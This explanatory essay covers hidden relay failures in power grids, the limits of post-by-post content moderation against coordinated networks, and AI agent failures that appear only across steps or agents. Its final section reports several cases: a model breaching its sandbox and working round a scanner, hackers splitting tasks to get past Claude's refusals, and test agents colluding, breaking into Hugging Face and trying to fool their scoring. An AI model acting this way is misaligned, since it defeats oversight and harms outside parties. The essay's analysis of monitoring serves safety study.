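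Voltage exceeded 110% of normal for 16 seconds. A chapter of the European panel's final report (2026) explains that this did not count as a voltage violation on the European scale for classifying incidents after they happen, because the voltage must stay that high for more than 30 seconds. The oscillations did not meet any of the scale's criteria either. An alarm with the same 30-second rule would not have gone off before the blackout.

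### Hidden failures and the 70% figure

Faulty relays can also spread a disturbance. A *hidden failure* is a defect that has no effect in normal conditions and causes a wrong trip only when something else goes wrong nearby. The backup relay with a stuck timer is a typical example. Barnes and colleagues list hardware faults, bad electrical connections, incorrect settings, unsuitable designs and operator errors among the causes of hidden failures.

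Opening a line can trigger hidden failures in the relays on any line that meets it at either end. Suppose there are six such lines, and each has a 1% chance of tripping wrongly. Each trip then causes 0.06 more on average, so the chain nearly always ends quickly. But wrong trips become more likely as the remaining lines carry more power. If the chance rises to 20%, each trip causes 1.2 more on average, and the chain can keep growing. Hidden failures are therefore much more dangerous when the grid is already heavily loaded.

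According to Arun Phadke and James Thorp's *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (1996), protective relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75% of the significant disturbances that NERC reported from 1984 to 1988. Involvement is broader than misoperation, and it does not mean that relays started the disturbances. Engineers often repeat that relay misoperations were involved in about 70% of wide-area disturbances, a figure that probably derives from this one.

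Tamronglak's thesis, *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* (1994), examined NERC's annual disturbance reports and found that relay failures played a very important part in cascades. *A stochastic study of hidden failures in power system protection* (1999) found that the last five major events on the western North American grid all involved false trips of line relays or generator protection, though five events are a very small sample.

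Relays have many chances to be involved in a large disturbance because so many of them operate. The percentage is also a poor measure of how risky an ordinary misoperation is. Even if each of the 34 significant events in 2024 that involved misoperations had included three of them, those 102 misoperations would be less than a tenth of that year's 1,085.

The Sammis-Star trip is also hard to classify because the relay followed its settings. It counts as a disturbance involving relays but not as a relay defect, so testing every relay for defects would not have found the problem.

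### Three kinds of wider scheme

Engineers have built schemes that protect the grid as a whole. The table shows how they differ in where they are located, what they are allowed to do and how much of the grid they monitor. The response times are typical design values and include the time to open a breaker.

| Scheme | Place | View | Authority | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underfrequency load shedding | Relays at many substations | Frequency, which reflects the whole grid's balance | Disconnect a fixed group of customers | 0.1–0.5 seconds after frequency crosses a threshold |
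| Remedial action scheme | A controller linked to several sites | Selected breakers, flows and voltages | Carry out a prepared response, such as tripping a generator | 0.1–0.3 seconds to keep generators in step; seconds to minutes for an overheating line |
| Wide-area protection | A regional or central computer | Synchronised measurements from many sites | Adjust, trip or separate parts of the grid | About 0.2–1 second |

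### Underfrequency load shedding

Frequency falls when generators supply less power than customers use, because the missing energy comes from the generators' rotating parts, which slow down. The initial rate of change is roughly

df/dt = −f₀ × d / (2H),

where f₀ is the normal frequency and d is the shortfall as a share of the generators' rated output. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotating parts could supply that output.

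With a normal frequency of 60 hertz, a shortfall of 20% and an H of 4 seconds, frequency falls by 1.5 hertz a second. It reaches 59.3 hertz, a common threshold for the first round of load shedding, in just under half a second. Load shedding then has about 1.2 seconds to work before frequency would reach 57.5 hertz, where relays start to disconnect generators to prevent damage.

Each relay disconnects its customers if the grid's frequency falls below its threshold, and thresholds vary between relays. If the first disconnections restore the balance between supply and demand, the frequency recovers and the relays with lower thresholds do nothing. The frequency each relay measures reflects what the others have disconnected, so the relays don't need to exchange messages and the scheme keeps working when communications fail.

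Frequency-based load shedding depends on frequency being a good guide to what is wrong. In August 2003, relays in the United States and Canada shed roughly 25,000 megawatts of demand, including more than 10,000 in New York. But the north-eastern grid was swinging violently, and its frequency was no longer the same everywhere. Generators were also disconnecting at the same time as customers, which undid much of the benefit. The Task Force found that owners had not coordinated many generators' protection settings with the load shedding. Some generators tripped when voltage fell only to 90% of normal, although a motor typically stalls at about 70%.

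Load shedding can also cut too much demand. When Ontario separated from western New York, 2,300 megawatts of Ontario's hydroelectric generation stayed connected to the New York side. Load shedding had already reduced demand there, and frequency rose to 63.4 hertz. Five American nuclear units then tripped because the frequency was too high, while the rest of Ontario was short of power. Still, most of New England and the Canadian Maritimes survived as a separate grid, partly because load shedding and local generation balanced supply and demand.

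In Spain, load shedding started as planned, but it responds to falling frequency, and the frequency fell only after high voltage had already driven many generators off the grid. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, explains that disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further, because the lines then carry less power. The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for this review, which criticises the grid operator's decisions that morning but agrees with the official panel on the limits of load shedding. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, also says that its defence systems activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind.

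Rooftop solar creates another difficulty for load shedding, which disconnects circuits to reduce demand. If a local circuit has 10 megawatts of demand and 12 megawatts of solar output, disconnecting it removes 2 megawatts from the grid's supply. EPRI reports that load shedding has delivered less than expected in major events over the past five years. The European panel recommends blocking a relay from disconnecting a circuit that is sending power back to the grid.

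### Remedial action schemes

A remedial action scheme carries out a response that engineers have prepared for a particular event. Suppose studies show that nearby generators will fall out of step if lines X and Y both open while carrying more than 2,000 megawatts. The engineers can program a controller to disconnect 800 megawatts of generation whenever both lines open above that level. A relay on either line could not make this decision alone, because the loss of one line doesn't require disconnecting generation.

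Grid-wide schemes are designed to act faster than an operator could, so engineers have to decide months or years in advance what the schemes will do. If a device takes 17 milliseconds to detect an open line, two messages take 20 milliseconds each, the controller takes 10 and the breaker takes 50, the scheme acts in about 0.12 seconds.

Grid-wide schemes cannot prepare for every combination of outages. A grid with 1,000 lines and transformers has 499,500 possible pairs of outages and about 166 million sets of three. Studies concentrate on the combinations that seem likely or especially dangerous, and long cascades soon produce combinations that were not studied. In 2003, the Task Force considered whether a region could have separated itself from its neighbours in time, but found no event or symptom that could have triggered such a scheme soon enough. The separation might also have caused swings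 as damaging as those it was meant to prevent.

A broken communication link can stop the scheme from receiving word of the event or sending the response. Acting when no response is needed may be worse, because a distance relay that trips wrongly usually removes one line, while the scheme in the example would remove 800 megawatts. These schemes can also have hidden failures, and Elizondo de la Garza includes them in a catalogue of 33 hidden failure modes. Engineers can reduce the risk of unneeded action by requiring two controllers to agree, but then a fault in either can prevent a necessary response.

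High voltage is particularly hard for these schemes to handle because, as EPRI points out, disconnecting either customers or generators tends to make it worse. A scheme might instead connect reactors, order batteries to charge or change the reactive output of power plants. In an extreme case, it could black out the affected area to save the rest of the grid, but EPRI calls this very risky and recommends permanent voltage-control equipment.

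### Wide-area protection

Wide-area protection combines measurements taken at almost the same instant in many places. Devices called *phasor measurement units* record the size and timing of the voltage, often 30 or 60 times a second, and set their clocks by satellite. The difference in timing between two places, which engineers express as an angle, indicates how heavily loaded the grid between them is. If the angle keeps growing, the generators in the two places may be about to fall out of step.

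In Michigan in 2003, one line opened at 16:10:36.2 and automatically reconnected less than a second later, when the voltage angle across its breaker was already 70 degrees. By 16:10:38.4, Michigan's eastern and western high-voltage networks had separated. A wide-area scheme could probably have detected the change within those 2.2 seconds, but it would also have needed a safe response ready to carry out.

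Ordinary control-room measurements were too slow to capture the fast swings that began at 16:10:36. The system that recorded flows into Michigan covered a wide area, but it took a reading only every two seconds, and the Task Force notes that it missed the swings.

Wide-area protection depends on accurate clocks and fast, reliable communication links. At 60 hertz, a clock error of one millisecond changes the measured angle by 21.6 degrees, enough to make a healthy grid look stressed. When some measurements arrive late, the computer may act too late if it waits for them, or miss evidence it needs if it goes ahead without them. If it can trip many breakers, a single wrong decision can black out a region. For this reason, operators often use these measurements for monitoring and alarms and leave the tripping to local relays.

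Local relays sometimes contain a disturbance. In 2025, relays on the lines between Spain and France detected that the two grids had fallen out of step and disconnected them, and the rest of Europe kept its power. EPRI reports that the industry has been moving away from separating grids unless it has to, because connected regions can help each other.

### What changed after the events

Many of the repairs changed how individual devices respond. The new settings came from studies of the whole grid, but the devices still acted on local measurements. After 2003, NERC told transmission owners to review zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kilovolts and above, and the Task Force wanted the review to include important lines at lower voltages. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) approved mandatory rules for the United States that require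 relays to detect faults reliably without restricting how much power a line can carry. Under one criterion, a relay must not trip at 150% of the current its line is rated to carry for about four hours, even if the voltage has fallen to 85% of normal.

The Task Force's modelling also indicated that a different local check, automatic load shedding based on low voltage, might have helped in 2003. If north-eastern Ohio had had it, load shedding might have started by 16:09:06 and reduced the overloads that spread the cascade. The Task Force also recommended recorders with satellite-synchronised clocks and better regional displays for operators. These give people a wider view but do not disconnect equipment automatically.

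Spanish authorities began by changing an operating procedure in June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*. The European panel later recommended that generators respond to voltage directly, that operators check protection settings, and that shunt reactors switch automatically. It also called for more monitoring of oscillations and for defence plans that cover rapid voltage changes. All its recommendations are voluntary.

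Automatic switching of reactors and similar equipment has worked elsewhere. During a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, local controllers switched 35 devices in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse, according to EPRI. The French grid operator switches about half of its equipment of this type automatically. Engineers need to coordinate the controllers' settings carefully, because too many devices switching at once could push the voltage too far the other way.

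Most of the work on data centres has yet to be done. After the 2024 event, NERC recommended that grid operators study how much demand a fault could disconnect, monitor such losses and consider them when setting automatic reclosing. According to Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, NERC issued a wider alert about large users in September 2025. FERC ordered mandatory standards on 16 July 2026, six days before the 3,800-megawatt event. NERC must submit the first phase by 31 December 2026, but PJM expects it will be 2027 before data centres are required to stay connected through brief changes in voltage and frequency.

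## What does content moderation miss when it judges one post at a time?

Like a power grid, a large social media platform checks its smallest parts first. Most of its rules apply to single posts, and software can check a post against a rule within seconds. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) describes how Facebook originally relied on users to report posts, which its staff then reviewed one by one. The company has since added faster checks, and a few that look at more than one post at a time.

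### From upload to investigation

The table shows the main checks that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses in 2026.

| Check | View | Usual time to act | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | One account's recent actions | Immediate | Block further actions |
| Matching | One item and a store of known violations | Seconds | Remove the item |
| Classifiers | Mostly one item | Seconds | Remove it, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer |
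| Human review, including of user reports | One item, or a profile and a few recent posts | Hours or days | Remove the item or restrict the account |
| Strikes | One account's violations over a year | At each new violation | Warn, remove features or disable the account |
| Network investigations | Many accounts, pages and groups, with outside evidence | Often weeks or months | Remove the whole network |

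Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes the automatic checks. Matching looks for copies or near copies of links, text, images, audio and video that Meta has already found to break its rules. Classifiers are AI models that estimate whether an item breaks a rule, and they can sometimes detect a violation that nobody has seen before. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a separate system uses the classifier's prediction to decide whether to delete the item, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer.

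In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million items from Facebook in the European Union on its own initiative, 81% of them automatically. The automatic share was 99% for spam, but only 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Judging a threat often requires context, because friends may use the same words jokingly.

Human reviewers handle user reports and items that software selects. Software ranks the queue by how severe the possible violation is, how fast the item is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. When people in the EU reported Facebook content as illegal, human reviewers made every decision, and the median time to a first action was 9.2 hours.

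When Meta removes a post, it may also give the account a strike. Strikes expire after a year, according to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation. The first strike usually brings only a warning. On Facebook, a user with two to six strikes can lose features such as posting in groups, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024), and an account that reaches a higher threshold loses access altogether.

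Strikes record only the posts that a platform has judged to be violations, so an account with a hundred posts that each fall just short of a violation has no strikes.

The Oversight Board case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face, and a third called her a "whore". Meta reviewed the three together only after she complained to employees she knew. Its first review removed only the insult, and its second found the threats and disabled the account. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, but on Instagram these restrictions only prevent live broadcasts. Checking either bullseye post promptly would have been enough, because each broke a rule by itself and the violation was therefore not emergent.

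Network investigations have the widest scope but are slower. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian operation that began targeting English speakers in summer 2025 and that Meta removed in the last quarter of that year. Some accounts posed as "creators", such as political scientists, and others amplified their posts.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would gradually let AI make more moderation decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests a new system found more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People still make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. Most of the reported gains come from judging single items better, which does not by itself reveal a campaign spread over many accounts. One system looks somewhat more widely, checking an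 account's profile and posting patterns as well as its name to find impersonators. Meta says this system cut user reports of people impersonating public figures by 80%.

### Stop the Steal

On the night of the November 2020 US presidential election, a supporter of Donald Trump created a Facebook group called Stop the Steal, which promoted the false claim that Trump's opponents were stealing the election. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* reports that the group gained more than 300,000 members within 24 hours. Facebook removed it on 5 November, but similar groups quickly replaced it. On 6 January 2021, Trump supporters attacked the US Capitol.

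Facebook researchers studying harmful networks then wrote an internal report on the movement. BuzzFeed News published the text in April 2021, without some of the graphics. According to NPR (2021), the whistleblower Frances Haugen later included the report in her disclosures to Congress and the financial regulator.

The researchers combined classifier measurements of how much hate speech and incitement each group contained with data on who had invited whom and who had exchanged messages or responded to one another's posts. To map the movement, they started with the 6,450 users who most often used language that denied the legitimacy of the election, then added people who had interacted with those users and who also used such language or seemed likely to.

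Invitations brought in 67% of the people who joined Stop the Steal groups, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. The largest group had 137 "super-inviters", who had each invited more than 500 people, and 88 of them also ran other Stop the Steal groups. The researchers thought that 125 of the 137 had probably disguised where they lived.

In the published text, 67% is the share of members who joined through an invitation from anyone. BuzzFeed News' own story credits the 137 super-inviters with that whole share, which the text doesn't support. If people accepted invitations from the busiest 0.3% of inviters as often as other invitations, those inviters accounted for about a fifth of the growth. A third of members joined without an invitation, and 82% of inviters invited fewer than ten people. A few organisers therefore had a large influence on a movement that also had wide support.

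Facebook's checks mostly missed the connection between the groups. Many posts and comments broke no rule on their own. Facebook could remove a group once it had enough violations, but it assessed each group separately, and supporters had backup groups ready. The researchers concluded, "Early focus on individual violations made us miss the harm in the broader network."

However, some of the harm was visible without mapping the network. According to BuzzFeed News, nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups had at least five items that Facebook classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of all civic groups. Part of this gap may reflect size, since a large, busy group will reach five such items sooner than a small one. But the gap suggests that comparing groups could have revealed a problem before anyone studied the inviters.

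The researchers also knew how events had turned out when they chose what to measure. Of the 6,450 most active users, 4,025 (62%) had interacted directly with another user in that group, but the researchers gave no comparable figure for a football club's supporters or a peaceful campaign. The report therefore can't show how many harmless movements the same signals would flag. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that the report was not definitive and came from one of many teams studying the events.

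The wider view may have helped with a later movement, the Patriot Party. The researchers tracked it through the Stop the Steal network, and Facebook restricted groups that drew large numbers of users from groups it had removed. The Patriot Party never grew as large as Stop the Steal. The researchers credit what they had learned, but the two movements were also competing for supporters. Only 1.1% of members of the Stop the Steal groups that Facebook acted against joined a Patriot Party group that it also acted against.

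### No rule for the whole to break

Even if Facebook had mapped the whole movement, it would have needed a rule to judge it by. Its policy on *coordinated inauthentic behaviour* covers networks of accounts that work together to mislead people through false identities, but most Stop the Steal organisers were real people using their own accounts. The researchers admitted that Facebook had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm".

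Facebook therefore had rules for parts of the movement but no rule for the movement as a whole, and Stop the Steal was emergent only in the looser sense that Bisconti and colleagues use. Such a rule is difficult to write. The researchers regarded each person's speech as protected and attributed the harm to the movement, but they noted that a human rights campaign might recruit members just as quickly. Facebook also classified Stop the Steal and "Storm the Capitol" differently, so it could not add up strikes across the two. Its enforcement teams labelled cases inconsistently, which made it hard to trace repeat offenders.

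In September 2021, Facebook announced that it would also act against "coordinated social harm" by real users, and removed accounts and groups linked to Querdenken, a German movement against pandemic restrictions. Some later changes have focused more on individual posts. In March 2026, Meta moved its rules on conspiracy networks into its general policy on violence and incitement. It now removes QAnon or Antifa content when it also shows signs of a threat, so a link to the network is apparently no longer enough.

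In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. Enforcement mistakes in the United States then fell by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A platform that removes less usually makes fewer wrongful removals, so this figure does not show whether Meta's checks became more accurate.

### Linking accounts in a graph

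Researchers usually detect coordination by looking for accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) uses a common method. It first connects each account to the hashtags, web links, phrases, images and reposted accounts it has shared. It then connects accounts to one another according to how much of this material they share. In the resulting *graph*, a set of points joined by lines, a dense cluster may be a coordinated group.

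Suppose five accounts share these links in one week:

| Account | Links shared |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| D | 1, 6, 7, 8 |
| E | 1, 6, 9, 10 |

A common measure of similarity between two accounts divides the number of links they both posted by √(*a* × *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of links each account posted. Every account here posted 4 links, so the score is the number of links both posted divided by 4. A and B score 1 with each other, and each scores 0.75 with C. D and E score 0.5 with each other, and every other pair scores 0.25.

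With a threshold of 0.6, the graph joins A, B and C to one another and leaves D and E unconnected. With a threshold of 0.4, it also joins D to E. With a threshold of 0.2, it joins all five accounts, because they all shared link 1, which might be the day's main news story. A check on A alone would find four ordinary links and nothing connecting A to B or C.

Timing can strengthen the evidence, but researchers disagree about how close together in time two actions must be. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) counts a repost as fast if it comes within ten seconds of the original post, while one method evaluated in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) uses a window of seven days. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) removes weak connections between accounts, then keeps only the best-connected accounts. This reduces false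 alarms but may discard less active members of an operation.

How suspicious a coincidence is depends on what ordinary users would do. Suppose 10,000 fans of a band all share the same three links, each at a random moment over 24 hours. The chance that two given fans post one link within a minute of each other is about 1 in 720, and the chance that they do so for all three is about 1 in 370 million. There are about 50 million pairs of fans, so even one such pair would be surprising. But if all the fans post within an hour of each link's release, the chance rises to about 1 in 30 for one link and 1 in 28,000 for all three, and about 1,800 pairs would match by coincidence. A check that ignored the release times would flag many of these fans as coordinated.

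In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) measured how much such assumptions matter. They used data on 26 known information operations, mixed with ordinary accounts, and examined seven kinds of action, such as reposting the same post or using the same hashtag. Under each of four assumptions about chance, they calculated a *p-value* for each pair of accounts, the probability that chance would bring the two accounts' actions at least as close together as observed. One assumption let each account act at any time during its active period, and another allowed for an item's changing popularity. They then searched for groups of accounts with unusually low p-values.

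They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation) with recall (the share of the operation's accounts that the method flags). A perfect score is 1. The best median was 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same posts. An earlier method based on the same action reached 0.34. Across all the operations and single kinds of action, the best of the four assumptions gave a median of 0.40.

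When Iannucci and colleagues combined all seven kinds of action, median precision was between 4% and 22%, depending on the assumption about chance, so at least 78% of the accounts flagged in a typical operation were not known members. The researchers also supplied the number of accounts to look for, which an investigator would not have. Some of the apparent errors might be members that the platform missed, but the precision is much too low to justify automatic removal.

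Nearly all the data contained dense clusters, whether or not the operation was present, and most of these clusters were denser than the operation itself. A dense cluster is therefore weak evidence of deception. Comparison with ordinary users is also necessary. According to Iannucci and colleagues' summary of *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, the statistical evidence for coordination between different states' operations disappeared once the analysis included ordinary accounts.

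### Why small groups are harder to find

Iannucci and colleagues also calculated how strong the evidence must be. They give each pair the score −ln *p* − 1, where *p* is the p-value. This score averages 0 for unconnected accounts and some higher value μ for coordinated ones. If *k* of *n* accounts are coordinated, the fast methods they analysed can detect that a group exists when μ exceeds the smaller of

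√n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / [k(k − 1)].

For a group of 50 among 10,000 accounts, this threshold is about 2.0, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.05 for each pair. For a group of 200, it is about 0.36, or a typical p-value of 0.26. A larger group has many more pairs, so the evidence from each pair can be weaker.

Slower methods might detect weaker signals, but no method can reliably detect the group of 50 when μ is below roughly 0.47, because the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss then add up to at least 0.34. These calculations assume that pairs behave independently apart from one coordinated group. Real users often react to the same events and to one another, which produces other dense groups and makes the coordinated one harder to detect.

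Combining evidence from several kinds of action should help, because the threshold falls by a factor of √*M* if *M* kinds provide independent evidence of equal strength. In the 26 operations, however, pairs that acted together usually did so in only one or two of the seven ways, and different members took part in different actions. Every operation that was in the range where fast methods should work after the evidence was combined was already there for at least one kind of action.

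### Influence networks that use AI

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that every influence network it describes used generative AI, even if only to create profile pictures. One of them, a commercial operation in Israel, used AI to write comments that suited the posts they appeared under, which made the operation's main accounts look popular. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts in this network.

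AI lets each account phrase the same message differently, so similar wording is a less useful clue to coordination. But the accounts still have to draw attention to what the operation is promoting, and a graph of who comments on whose posts can reveal this even if no two comments share a phrase. Meta says it found the networks through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, and that these methods still work. Its evidence comes from the networks it caught, so it doesn't show how many it missed. Meta had not yet seen attackers extensively use AI agents that plan and adapt on their own, but it expects defenders' current advantage to be temporary.

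Operators can also divide a campaign into smaller parts, just as someone might split a forbidden task among several accounts on an AI service. After years of enforcement, the people behind Doppelganger, a long-running Russian influence campaign, added several smaller campaigns to their original high-volume operation. One had ten Facebook accounts, seven Pages and four Instagram accounts. By the formula above, a group of 21 among 10,000 accounts would need a μ of 5 for the fast methods to detect it, about two and a half times the threshold for a group of 50. Investigators may still find such a group through other evidence, such as the websites it promotes.

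Meta also found about 575,000 mostly inactive accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to hold until they looked older and more trustworthy. A graph of shared posts cannot connect accounts that have not posted, so to detect them before they become active, a platform has to look for patterns in how people created them.

### Protest, fandom and surveillance

Ordinary people also coordinate. Protest organisers agree on a slogan and a time, and fans may all post the same hashtag when a song comes out. Their accounts can cluster as densely as a network of fake ones. Critics object that group-level checks can punish people for doing as a group what each is allowed to do alone. The checks also require extensive surveillance. Facebook's researchers counted private messages as connections between users, and they traced the contacts of the most active users to find others in the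 movement. A government could use the same record of connections to find dissidents.

Platforms already make many mistakes with narrower checks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, about one in ten removals was an error, although these errors affected fewer than one in a thousand of all items produced. A mistake about a whole account or group silences far more speech than one about a single post. Down (2025) reported in *Meta shuts down global accounts linked to abortion advice and queer content* that Meta had removed or restricted accounts belonging to more than 50 organisations, including abortion providers and queer groups. Campaigners called this one of the biggest waves of censorship on Meta's platforms in years. It isn't clear that group-level checks were responsible, but the case shows how much speech decisions about accounts can affect.

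One reply is that platforms should judge behaviour and not opinions. Meta says its action against coordinated inauthentic behaviour depends on deception and coordination, regardless of what the accounts say. Coordination alone doesn't break the rule, which gives some protection to protesters who use their real identities but also leaves the platform without grounds to act when real people coordinate to cause harm. Joan Donovan, then a disinformation researcher at Harvard, criticised Facebook for using inauthenticity to decide when to act.

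Facebook's researchers suggested treating rapid growth as a sign of harm when a group also contains a lot of hate or incitement. This rule would spare most fan clubs, but the platform would again have to judge what people say. The rule could also penalise a peaceful majority for comments by a violent minority, or by opponents who joined to get the group removed.

A platform can also slow a group's growth before considering removal. Facebook already limited each person to 100 invitations a day, and during the rise of Stop the Steal it added an hourly limit on some invitations to new groups. Enforcing such limits only requires counting each account's invitations, not mapping anyone's contacts. The limits also don't affect most people, since 82% of inviters invited fewer than ten people. If a limit is a mistake, the platform can lift it without having deleted anything.

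The researchers found that the Stop the Steal groups still grew substantially under the invitation limits, which allowed each person 100 invitations a day. At that rate, the 137 super-inviters in the largest group could together invite 68,500 people in five days. Stricter limits might work better, but they would also hinder a lawful protest that has only a few days to gather support.

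## Which failures of AI agents appear only across steps, agents or accounts?

Facebook's researchers had to infer the plans of Stop the Steal's organisers from their posts and invitations. Operators of AI agents often have more direct evidence, because many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This *chain of thought* can reveal a plan that no single action shows, although the model's aim may not appear in it. A check on one agent can therefore sometimes find a violation that would otherwise appear only over many steps or across a group.

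The table sorts six cases from 2025 and 2026 by what each check could have seen. "One agent" means the agent's whole record, including its reasoning.

| Case and class | Single action | One agent | Group | Whole deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long-running model gets past a scanner (sequence) | A step that looks acceptable | The plan, stated in its reasoning | Nothing more | Nothing more |
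| Hackers divide an espionage campaign among agents (relational) | An ordinary technical request | One part of the campaign | How the parts fit together | Links to the hackers' other sessions, but not the harm to victims |
| Agents break into Hugging Face (local and relational) | Use of other people's credentials | The decision to cheat | Messages and division of labour | Overload of a shared service, but little of what happened on outside servers |
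| Agents flood a job queue (aggregate) | A valid request | A very high request rate | The total load | The total load |
| Sellers match prices (relational) | A plausible price | A pricing strategy | Equal prices, and whether they exceed cost | The same |
| Agents sabotage one another (local, with a relational cause) | An attack on another agent's work | A plan for sabotage | The conflicting instructions behind it | The same |

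### One agent over many steps

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods without help. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access, then paused it because the model kept looking for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models.

One breach occurred in a test based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on an internal messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the isolated environment that was supposed to block such access, and then posted the results. This was a local violation, since a check could have caught it by comparing that one post's destination with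 OpenAI's instruction. But only a gate would have prevented the harm, because other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, even though OpenAI soon closed the submission.

In another breach, which is closer to a sequence violation, a model working on a problem tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then got past the scanner through steps that could each look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the outcome. A check with this agent's full record, and no other agent's, could have connected these steps with the blocked attempt. It wouldn't have needed to infer the purpose, because the model wrote in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was trying to get round the scanner.

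OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replays are weak evidence, because the model may not have tried the same actions again. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. A check on single commands could have caught it, so those checks are still needed alongside a monitor that follows the whole session.

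### One campaign divided among many agents

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used its Claude models for cyber-espionage. Anderson explains in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. Neither the models' refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped the hackers at first.

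A check on a single request would have had trouble detecting the campaign because security staff make many of the same requests when they test their own company's defences. A check on one of the agents carrying out the subtasks would have covered more requests, but only those in that agent's part of the campaign. The agent that divided the work may have had more information about the whole campaign, depending on what the hackers told it. To recognise the campaign reliably, a check would have had to combine the records of the agents involved.

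If Anthropic treats everything a customer does as one part, the campaign is a sequence violation by that customer's account rather than a relational violation, and a check on the account is wide enough to cover it. If a campaign extends over several accounts, the operator must first work out that they belong together, as platforms must with influence networks. If the attackers give some of the work to another company's model, no single operator has the full record. Anderson adds that models published for anyone to run are especially vulnerable because their protection relies on refusals. These models may also run without any monitoring.

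An operator can also avoid having to monitor across steps, agents or accounts by blocking every request in a dangerous field. Anderson mentions that Anthropic's newer classifiers attempt this for the highest-risk fields, though a task split into parts may still succeed in other fields. Like letting two processes write only in alternate seconds, this rule also prevents a lot of legitimate work.

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

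In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But all the agents could fetch software packages from a shared service called Artifactory. They began leaving messages for one another there and exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. Agents in training runs had already done both in May.

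The table gives the main warning signs, mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Level | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Component | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected an agent scanning the research network | Group | Responders found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
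| 4 July | Artifactory stopped working under sustained agent activity | System | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the service |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | Outside OpenAI's boundary | OpenAI asked the next day whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | System | OpenAI investigated, and connected its agents with the intrusion on 20 July |

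The outage looks like an aggregate violation because it resulted from the total activity of many agents. However, some of them had already taken control of the service, so not all of that activity was acceptable on its own.

A wider view would probably have made little difference on 27 June, because the responders had already traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to communicate. They needed a rule requiring them to stop the test, or someone with the authority and willingness to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

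Rebuilding Artifactory wiped the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July, an agent extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another ran its own commands there. By the next morning, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

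*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs these days from the message board and about 1,300 agent records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

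Most of these agents apparently had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They tried to find out how OpenAI scored the test so that they could fool the scoring program. They wrongly assumed it would check how they had obtained their answers. Many already had an answer that the program would have accepted, so the attack gained them nothing.

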